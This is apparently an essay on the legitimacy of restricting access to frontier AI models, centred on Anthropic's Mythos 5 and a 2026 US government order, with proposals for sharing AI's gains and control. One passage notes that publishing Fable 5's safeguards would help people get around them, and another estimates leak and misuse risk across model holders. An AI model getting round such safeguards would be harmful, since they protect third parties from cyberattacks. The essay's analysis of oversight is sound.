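Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so a company that served only Kenyans would fall well short of 100 million people. A company that served only Ohio would too, but Ohioans share most of their banks and software suppliers with the rest of the United States. The figure wasn't a strict cutoff, and starting with widely used software makes sense because a repair protects everyone who runs it, including Kenyans.

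On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a public model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic couldn't easily sort the customers of a shared service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was left without access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

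Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again, without saying publicly how it was choosing them (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). By July 1 it had lifted all the controls, still without an explanation (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). ENISA got Mythos 5 in September after negotiating with Anthropic (The New Indian Express, 2026, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*).

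### Consent and market choice

The philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) makes the best-known modern case for letting owners decide whom to serve. It argues that people own what they make with resources they acquired fairly, and that nobody has a right to trade with an owner who doesn't want to. Investors chose to fund Anthropic and researchers chose to work there, so on this view Anthropic may serve a German bank and turn away a Kenyan one without wronging it.

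Nozick accepted one limit, adapted from John Locke: taking something as property must not leave others worse off. He thought a medical researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on his own terms stays within this limit, because patients who don't get the drug are no worse off than if he had never invented it.

Mythos fits that example poorly. A bank is worse off than before if its attackers get a tool like Mythos and the bank doesn't. Anthropic tried to prevent this by giving defenders access first, but it also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If those companies would have succeeded anyway, Anthropic has done little harm to a bank without access, and the defenders' early repairs may have helped it. If Anthropic's work led those companies to build their models sooner, Anthropic caused part of the harm.

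Consent is also weaker evidence of legitimacy when one side needs the deal much more, as Emerson's theory of power and dependence implies. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes a standard, explored by Thomas Christiano, under which each side's bargaining power should match how much it has at stake. Capitec needed Mythos far more than Anthropic needed Capitec, but it had less bargaining power. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest version of Mythos costs the same as its public counterpart, but organizations have to apply for it. Access therefore depends more on Anthropic's approval than on price.

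### The authority of the home state

Many democratic theorists hold that the right to rule comes from citizens making laws together as equals. Anthropic is subject to American law, so if the elected government permits a decision by the company, or makes the decision itself, then on this view each citizen has had an equal share in authorizing it. Ohioans who dislike the result have the same complaint as any outvoted minority, and they can vote for someone else.

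Anna Stilz, one of the critics Fung and Gray discuss, argues that self-determination belongs to people who share values and priorities, and that giving outsiders influence can undermine it. On this view, Kenyans can object if an American decision about AI treats them unjustly, but not simply because they had no say in it. They have no complaint if the decision turns out well and violates nobody's rights.

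Fung and Gray test this idea with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The project gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Fung and Gray ask whether the losing countries should have a say even if the United States is well governed and its people support the project. Stilz could reply that those countries have claims of justice against the United States. But American institutions would then decide whether the harm to foreigners was serious enough to matter.

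The June order is a hard case for this theory, even for voters in Ohio. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not meet that standard. Anthropic had an obvious interest, since the order took its best products off the market. But the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials never publicly explained the order. Secrecy can be justified when the details would help attackers, but a court or congressional committee could still review them in private. Without that review, voters have little basis for judging whether the government acted well.

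### A say for everyone a decision affects

Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that defining electorates by territory made sense because neighbors used to affect one another most. Living close together made their dealings more frequent, varied, deep and certain. Those features mattered morally, and distance was only a rough guide to them. Goodin concludes that now that people can have such dealings with others far away, the reasons for giving neighbors a vote also apply to distant people.

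If a laboratory's decisions regularly and seriously affect Kenyans, Kenyans should have a say in them, however well the decisions turn out. Goodin applies this principle to governments, but many writers extend it to companies. He proposes a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which people would vote only on matters that cross borders. Everyone could have one vote if this tier dealt with enough different matters for people's stakes to even out.

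A world body that dealt only with access to AI models wouldn't meet that condition, because a hospital patient in Nairobi and a farmer who never goes online have very different stakes in who gets Mythos. Giving more votes to people with more at stake would require a way to measure stakes, and Goodin notes that people would exaggerate theirs if asked.

Nozick objected early on that being greatly affected by a decision doesn't entitle people to vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, for example, they don't get to vote on whom she marries. Goodin can answer that some choices are private, and no majority may decide them. But a company that picks partners because an attack on each could harm 100 million people can't easily claim that its choice is private in the way a marriage is.

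Other critics object to the basic idea, including *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, a paper from Central European University, which argues that the principle's supporters haven't explained what is wrong with merely being affected by a decision. Laura Valentini, who couldn't vote in the Brexit referendum because she wasn't a British citizen, concluded that she deserved some influence because she contributed to British society, not because the result affected her. Her argument might give a say in what OpenAI does to Kenyans who have done work for it, but not to Kenyans in general. In 2023 Time reported that an OpenAI contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text.

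A narrower principle gives a say only to people who are subject to a law or command. Nobody commands a Kenyan bank when Anthropic turns it down, so the bank would have no claim to a say. Goodin points out that even this principle reaches beyond borders, because states apply some of their laws to foreigners abroad. The American chip rule of November 2026, for example, applies to a Malaysian company that rents chips to a Chinese one. A Kenyan engineer living in Columbus, Ohio, is also subject to American law, and the June order specifically excluded such people.

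People can have a say in a decision without voting on it. Fung and Gray include weaker forms, such as requiring decision makers to review how their choices affect people. A Kenyan bank might be satisfied with a fair hearing and a reason for any refusal, which would be much easier to arrange than a worldwide vote.

### Freedom from domination

Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) revived an old idea of liberty, starts from the case of a slave with a kindly master. The master never interferes, but he could at any moment, and the slave has to live with that possibility. Pettit concludes that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if no one does, so a good outcome doesn't remove the complaint.

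Refusing to supply a model is less clearly a form of interference. Pettit thinks that refusing a fair deal sometimes counts as interference. In one of his examples, a pharmacist interferes with a patient by offering an urgently needed medicine only on extortionate terms. Nozick gives the example of a medical researcher who does much the same and, in Nozick's view, wrongs nobody. A bank without Mythos resembles Pettit's patient if it urgently needs the model and can't get an equivalent elsewhere.

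Marciniak offers a more detailed test for when a company's market power amounts to private government. The risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. By this test, Anthropic's hold over an excluded bank was strongest in the spring. It weakened as rivals caught up, and by September ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models. Anthropic published its general criteria, so its decisions were only partly opaque, but its announcement mentions no way to appeal.

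One objection to Pettit's theory is that it implies domination is everywhere. A large enough group of neighbors could always gang up on someone, and no law can entirely remove that possibility. If the possibility of interference is enough for domination, every strong country dominates Kenyans, and one more dependence changes little. Pettit can reply that laws and courts make some interference much harder to get away with, which is what people need. But that protection is stronger for Ohioans, who can sue in American courts and lobby Congress, than for Kenyans. A world body strong enough to protect Kenyans from the laboratories could also dominate Kenyans, unless something checked it too.

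### Power exercised through AI

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, argues that political philosophy has concentrated on states that make laws and punish people who break them, but that much power now works by shaping what people can do. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title term for computer systems that exercise power over people by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be.

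Anthropic's staff chose the Glasswing partners themselves, but the safeguards they set for Fable 5 automatically determined, request by request, which security work users could do. Anthropic acknowledged that many users complained the safeguards were too broad. A programmer in Ohio and one in Nairobi both faced these limits without having any part in setting them.

Lazar wants separate justifications for what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, a report on one of his lectures, explains that a good purpose isn't enough if the procedure is wrong. Preventing cyberattacks is a good purpose by almost any standard, but that doesn't mean that applicants got a fair procedure, or that a company or the Commerce Department was the right body to choose.

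Lazar also argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarizes his concern that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. The safeguards on Fable 5 raise this problem because publishing exactly how they work would help people get around them. An outside inspector could examine them in confidence, but users would then have to trust the inspector.

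### The case for leaving power where it is

Large companies can pay for research that hardly anyone else can afford, and Marciniak, who worries about their power, accepts that they can speed up innovation. In Glasswing, for example, attackers might have found some of the 10,000 flaws first if Anthropic had waited for governments to agree on a list of partners. An emergency can justify acting before anyone else has a say, but the company could still submit its choices to review afterward.

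That answer fails if one emergency follows another, and Anthropic expects the stakes of future releases to keep rising. Reviews can also be too slow to help. ENISA waited 90 days from the June order for Mythos 5, a quarter to a half of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected rivals to need.

The second defense is that cheap AI gives ordinary people power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power widely, and says OpenAI wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible. A Kenyan shopkeeper might well gain more from a capable assistant than from one vote among several billion in a world election. But The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman leaves out the alternative of many competing providers, and that OpenAI could give everyone access while remaining at the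 center. Users also don't control a service they can lose overnight, as Fable 5's customers did.

People may not need to control an AI model if they can switch to another. Anthropic's other models kept working in June, and the company said that a rival's public model could find the same flaws that had apparently alarmed the government. The complaint about control is much weaker for an ordinary chatbot with a dozen competitors than for a model with no equivalent. Some of the complaint may remain even when people can switch. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, the artist and researcher Anaïs Daly (2026) points out that people can be free to choose among options while having very little influence over which options there are.

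One defense of concentrated control under an elected government is that Americans can at least vote out the officials who supervise the laboratories, whereas nobody can vote out a chief executive. Kenyans can't vote in US elections, but the alternatives may be worse for them. Melissa Williams, another contributor to the debate that Fung and Gray survey, argues that the all-affected principle can guide limits on power but doesn't show how to create a body that can make binding decisions. A world body made up of today's governments would include many that don't answer to their own people. If only the US government can stop a dangerous laboratory, Kenyans may be safer with a supervisor they can't elect than with none.

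The most ambitious defense of concentrated control is that its good results justify the power itself. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in the 1980s that an authority is legitimate if people would do better, by their own reasons, to follow its judgment than to rely on their own. Anthropic probably knew more than any bank about what Mythos could do, and banks might have been safer accepting Anthropic's judgment than making their own rules. Raz added that this doesn't hold when deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly.

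Fung and Gray report that Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich make a similar point about philanthropy. The Gates Foundation gave some $100 million to fight AIDS in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell sharply, but infant and maternal deaths rose, and some critics say this was because well-paid AIDS jobs drew doctors and nurses away from other care. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the foundation should have given people in Botswana influence over its work even if that work had done only good, because it is disrespectful to decide what is good for other adults without consulting them.

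The paternalism objection doesn't fully apply to Mythos because Anthropic limited access mainly to protect third parties from attacks, much as a locksmith might refuse to sell lockpicks to strangers. The objection applies better to a laboratory that decides which kinds of AI would be good for Kenya. Good results are also a stronger defense for institutions with a public mandate. Central banks set interest rates without a vote, but legislatures gave them that power and can take it back, whereas Anthropic gave itself the power to choose who could use Mythos.

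### What people accept, and what laboratories promise

Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get access to Mythos but that it was right to limit it for now, according to TechCentral. His own bank was still outside the program, so he had a reason to complain, and his acceptance is evidence that the limits were perceived as legitimate. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic was entitled to choose who got access, because a company that hopes to get access has a reason not to criticize the one that grants it. German organizations were among those Anthropic added in June.

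A popular service can dominate its users in Pettit's sense if they depend on it and have no recourse. People may also distrust a well-founded arrangement. American regulators cleared the COVID-19 vaccines under existing law after public meetings and published trial results, but many Americans still didn't trust the decision.

Public anger is an uncertain guide to who should make decisions about AI. *AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) attributes both protests against data centers and unease about restricted models to the same failure to give people a say. The protests show that many people don't accept how companies and officials make decisions. But opposition to data centers seems to be mostly about local effects, so it tells us little about who should control access to a model.

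The laboratories say that they shouldn't decide alone. Altman writes that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and be "not just made by AI labs," though the word "just" still allows the laboratories a large role. A fair test of the promise is whether OpenAI accepts decisions it doesn't want. It did accept conditions from California's attorney general when it restructured in 2025, but it had little legal choice. The Decoder also questions whether the promise is consistent with the millions that AI laboratories spend on politics. Election spending is a legal part of democracy, but it gives a company and its leaders far more influence than other participants have.

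Anthropic's four standards for the government can also be applied to its own choice of partners. Anthropic published general criteria and technical reasons, which is more than the government did in June. Its announcement doesn't name the new partners or explain how Anthropic chose among organizations that met the criteria, so an outsider can't tell whether it treated applicants fairly. Anthropic consulted the US government and its existing partners about the expansion, but it doesn't mention consulting anyone on behalf of the organizations it left out.

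## Ways to spread AI capability, its gains and control over it

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of the state's oil income. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025. It gives Alaskans a share of the gains from oil, but it doesn't teach them to drill or give them a vote on where companies drill.

Some proposals to spread AI would spread capability, the ability to build or run advanced AI. Others would spread the gains, or give more people control over what the laboratories do. A proposal can achieve one of these without changing the others. Abilene, Texas, has computing power equivalent to a million H100 chips but no say over what OpenAI does with it. A ministry in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model gains a capable system but can't influence how the next one is built.

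### Regional technology hubs

The federal Tech Hubs program aims to build technology clusters in more of the United States. Congress authorized $10 billion for it in 2022 but had provided only a little over $800 million by July 2026, according to *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)*, a page by the Economic Development Administration, which runs the program. OpenAI expected to spend about $800 million on compute every six days in 2026. Congress added $41 million for fiscal 2026, according to America Achieves (2026), a nonprofit that supports the program. At that rate, reaching the authorized $10 billion would take more than 200 years.

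EDA's *U.S. Department of Commerce Intends to Invest $169 Million in Tech Hubs* (2026) lists the projects of the six hubs that won money in July 2026. They cover pharmaceuticals, quantum technology, minerals, forest products, nuclear energy and biological manufacturing, and none aims to build frontier AI. This choice is probably sensible, since $30 million can't start a frontier laboratory but can help existing industries. Brookings describes an earlier program that gave $65 million to a coalition that brings AI into Georgia's factories. Muro and Methkupally likewise advise regions with little AI activity to teach people to use AI and to demonstrate it on routine tasks.

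The program has also been unstable. In 2025 the Commerce Department canceled six awards made in the last days of the Biden administration, calling the selection rushed and the applications outdated. FedScoop reported that the July 2026 awards reused that money and that only two of the six earlier winners won again. A company deciding where to open a laboratory would have to allow for such reversals.

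The first large Tech Hubs awards were made in July 2024 and fund projects lasting up to five years, so it is too early to know whether they raise local incomes. Similar programs offer some early signs. Wink (2026) reports in *The US government is running the biggest pro-entrepreneurship experiment in American history* that, of 21 regional coalitions that won federal money in 2022, 11 built standing organizations and four won follow-on federal awards.

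The National Science Foundation's (NSF) larger program, Regional Innovation Engines, could pay 20 regions more than $3 billion over ten years, according to Brookings' *New awards signal the expansion of the place-based federal investment era*. The Builder Platform's *Measurable Progress. Lasting Impact* says the first $135 million attracted $1.4 billion from other sources, and the regions trained or hired more than 16,600 people. The Builder Platform works with the program, and its figures don't show how much of this would have happened anyway.

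### What the Tennessee Valley gained

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, roads and a canal in one of the poorest parts of the country. By 2000, the federal government had spent about $20 billion on it, in 2000 dollars. At its peak in the early 1950s, the subsidy per household was about 10 percent of a typical household's income.

*Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares the TVA's counties with counties in six similar authorities that Congress considered but never approved. Farm employment grew faster in the TVA counties while the subsidies lasted, then lost all of that gain. In 2000, four decades after the subsidies had nearly ended, manufacturing employment was still growing faster in the TVA counties. A temporary program can therefore create a lasting cluster, at least if it is very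 large.

The country as a whole gained less from the new cluster than the Tennessee Valley did. When one more worker joins a cluster, the combined gain to the others there is

gain to neighbors = ε × output per worker

where ε is the elasticity of productivity with respect to the cluster's size. If ε and output per worker are the same everywhere, the place a worker leaves loses exactly what the new place gains. Kline and Moretti found that ε was indeed the same across regions, so the clustering gains in the Tennessee Valley canceled out nationally. The dams and roads themselves still raised the productivity of American manufacturing by 0.3 percent. Over the long run, they put the program's benefits at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion.

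So a thriving Tech Hub in Missouri wouldn't prove that the country had gained. Evaluators would also have to ask where its companies and workers would otherwise have been.

### Whether a full-sized program would pay

Suppose Congress provided all $10 billion for Tech Hubs, and the program did as well as the TVA:

$10 billion × 23.8 / 17.3 ≈ $13.8 billion

The net gain would be about $3.8 billion. Suppose also that the hubs drew AI researchers from the Bay Area to clusters a tenth of its size. With Wiebe's corrected elasticity of 0.0588, each would produce about 13 percent less. If a researcher's work is worth $500,000 a year and the loss lasts ten years, each move costs

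0.127 × $500,000 × 10 ≈ $635,000

so the program would break even at about 6,000 moves ($3.8 billion / $635,000).

The result depends heavily on how much a researcher's work is worth. At $5 million a year, which may be closer to the true value for the best people at a frontier laboratory, the program would break even at about 600 moves. If Jin and colleagues are right that being near other companies adds little, the moves would cost almost nothing. The calculation ignores the cost of moving and the lower value of future money, and it assumes that the effects on other researchers cancel out.

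The least certain assumption is that the program would do as well as the TVA, which brought cheap power to a region that badly lacked it. Kline and Moretti warn that the TVA's net benefit probably depended on conditions when it began. With benefits a quarter lower, the program would barely cover its costs even if no researcher moved. Some voters might still support it because they value a narrower gap between regions for its own sake.

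### Computing power for outsiders

In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million program to give researchers, students and teachers more access to computing power through regional partnerships. It will start with 10 hubs, according to Bennet (2026), *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. At roughly $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, the full $100 million would buy about 2,700 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. At the speed assumed earlier for Abilene, those chips would take about three years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in state law.

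That is far too little to compete with OpenAI, but enough to study open-weight models and check some of the AI companies' claims. Publicly owned computers would also make researchers less dependent on the companies they study. In 2024, a federal pilot program, the National AI Research Resource, relied on contributions from 26 corporations as well as government agencies.

Countries can also share one facility, as European governments do at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, though Germany pays about a fifth of the contributions. This arrangement gives the members capability and control while keeping the researchers in one place.

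Several researchers have proposed a "CERN for AI", but AI would be harder to share than the physics results that CERN publishes. A frontier model has commercial and military value that its owners lose if everyone can copy it. The project's members would have to agree on who may use the model, and for what.

### Taxing AI where people use it

Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Ramzanali contrasts them with five larger technology companies that received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A higher tax on profits would reach those five but would raise nothing from the three laboratories yet.

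Jackson and Kanik find a related problem in their model when a monopoly supplies AI. In the early years the monopoly's profits are too small to compensate the workers whom AI replaces, so the government must also tax the people who build AI, whose pay is rising. The profits become large enough only later. In practice the federal government would have to levy this tax, because it can tax American citizens wherever they live, while a state loses those who move away.

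A House bill from August 2026, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax use instead of profit. Large AI companies would pay either 2 percent of the value of their tokens, the small units of text that models process, or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. If all of Anthropic's revenue in May had been taxable, the yearly bill would have been

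3% × $45 billion = $1.35 billion

or about $4 per American. The tax would raise far more if AI both grew quickly and put many people out of work.

Countries without a laboratory could levy such a tax too. In the version that Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Position*, Kenya would tax tokens sold to users in Kenya wherever the model runs, so moving the data center wouldn't reduce the tax. But the company could stop serving Kenya, or the US government could retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that countries act in groups.

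Counting tokens is difficult because companies can misreport them and the same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different languages and models. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts, but they acknowledge that reliable outside checks don't exist yet, so tax authorities would need access to the companies' systems. A tax on revenue avoids most of these problems, since companies already keep accounts.

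Customers can escape a tax on sales by running a downloaded model themselves. At a rate of 3 percent, few would do so, because two eight-chip servers cost about $600,000 and a customer would have to buy $20 million worth of tokens to save that much in tax. At 30 percent, the figure would be $2 million.

The free-market Reason Foundation opposes taxing computing power. Its piece *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings study that compares such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt tokens that businesses use to make other products. The exemption protects investment, but it would also cover much of the revenue of a company like Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses.

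Taxing data centers is simpler, because a meter already measures their electricity. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers larger than 1 megawatt, and she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters. The Saline Township site, running at full capacity all year, would owe

12.3 billion kilowatt-hours × $0.01 = $123 million a year

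The federal government would collect the money and could spend it anywhere. A state could levy the same tax, but developers might then build their next site in another state.

### Public shares and private promises

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. A federal fund would pay dividends and support housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Taxes don't have to be paid in cash. The LPE Project, a forum for legal scholars, cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

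The LPE Project puts the value of a half share in the largest AI companies at about $7 trillion. If a fund paid out 4 percent of that a year, each American would get about $820. The estimate implies a total value of $14 trillion, many times what the three laboratories were worth at the end of 2025, so it must include other companies or assume much higher prices. The laboratories pay no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to make payments.

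Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time, which suggests that such payments do little to discourage work. A fund that owns AI companies would be riskier than Alaska's, which spreads its money over many investments. Owners of AI companies can also move abroad or shift future projects there before a law takes effect, whereas oil deposits can't be moved to avoid a tax. California's billionaires had a similar chance to leave ahead of Proposition 40. Kenya couldn't use this kind of tax at all, since it has no authority over the companies' shares.

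Publicly owned shares in AI laboratories could also shift control if they carry votes. Half the votes in three leading laboratories would give the public a strong voice, but a president who directed the fund holding the shares could use those votes to make the laboratories obey. Nonvoting shares would avoid that danger but give the public only the financial gains.

Companies can promise to share gains without any law. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause," under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In their example schedule, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, now roughly $110 billion, and 1 percent on the next band. One that earned $200 billion would owe

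1% × ($200 billion − $110 billion) = $0.9 billion

The rates climb steeply above that, to 50 percent on profits of more than a tenth of world output.

From 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent instead. The stake is worth more to the nonprofit than the old arrangement if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but less if its profits become enormous, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. They will presumably choose the recipients, so the pledge would spread gains but not control.

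| Way to share gains | Who can impose it | How it could fail to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on tokens or AI revenue | Any country with users | Customers run downloaded models, or the company withdraws |
| Tax on data centers' electricity | Local, state or national government, if the law allows | Companies build the next site elsewhere |
| Tax paid in shares | The company's home country | Owners move future projects abroad before the law takes effect |
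| Company pledge | Only the company | The company changes its rules |

### Seats for the people affected

German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats on their supervisory boards, though shareholders can usually break a tie. In smaller firms the share is a third. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that freed newly founded stock companies from the one-third rule. Worker seats had little effect on wages or profits, and investment was, if anything, higher at companies that kept them. This is evidence against the fear that such seats drive investors away, but it also suggests that a minority of seats changes little.

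A German-style rule at OpenAI would give representation to its employees, most of whom live near its headquarters, but would do nothing for a bank in Nairobi. The Global Fund, which pays for programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, is a better model for representing people far away. Its board has 20 votes, ten for donors and ten for countries and groups that receive or deliver the aid, including people living with the diseases. A decision needs a two-thirds majority in both halves, so the recipient side can block it. Donors still decide how much to give, and they accepted the arrangement when they founded the fund. No laboratory has offered its customers a comparable veto.

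### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, usually chosen at random, to hear evidence and make recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended allowing abortion, and 66 percent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban in a binding referendum the next year. France's climate assembly depended on President Macron's 2019 promise to pass on its proposals "without filter," but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

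Anthropic ran a related experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an AI model, and researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. This shows that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. It didn't give the public control, because Anthropic designed the process and could ignore the result. Nobody outside the United States took part.

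### Access for several branches of government

Giving Congress and the courts access to models as capable as the president's would spread AI capability in order to protect control over it. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 for a similar reason, so that it would not have to rely on the president's budget figures. With its own AI system, a congressional committee could look for hidden instructions in military software or check the evidence behind an emergency order. That access would need protection from the president, who might otherwise pressure the laboratory to cut it off, as the executive branch did with foreign users' access to Mythos in June 2026.

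Each new holder of a powerful model is also another one to watch. Suppose that each holder has a 1 percent chance a year of letting it leak or misusing it badly, independently of the others. With 12 holders, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11 percent

and with 50 it is about 40 percent. If new holders are less careful than the first dozen, the figure is higher. More holders also mean more defenders, as Project Glasswing showed, so the balance depends on whether a model helps attackers more than defenders.

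The danger is smaller if outsiders use the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can record what they do and stop them. But this keeps both the weights and the power to cut people off in one place. A parliament that wants access nobody can withdraw needs its own copy of the model, which it would have to guard against theft.
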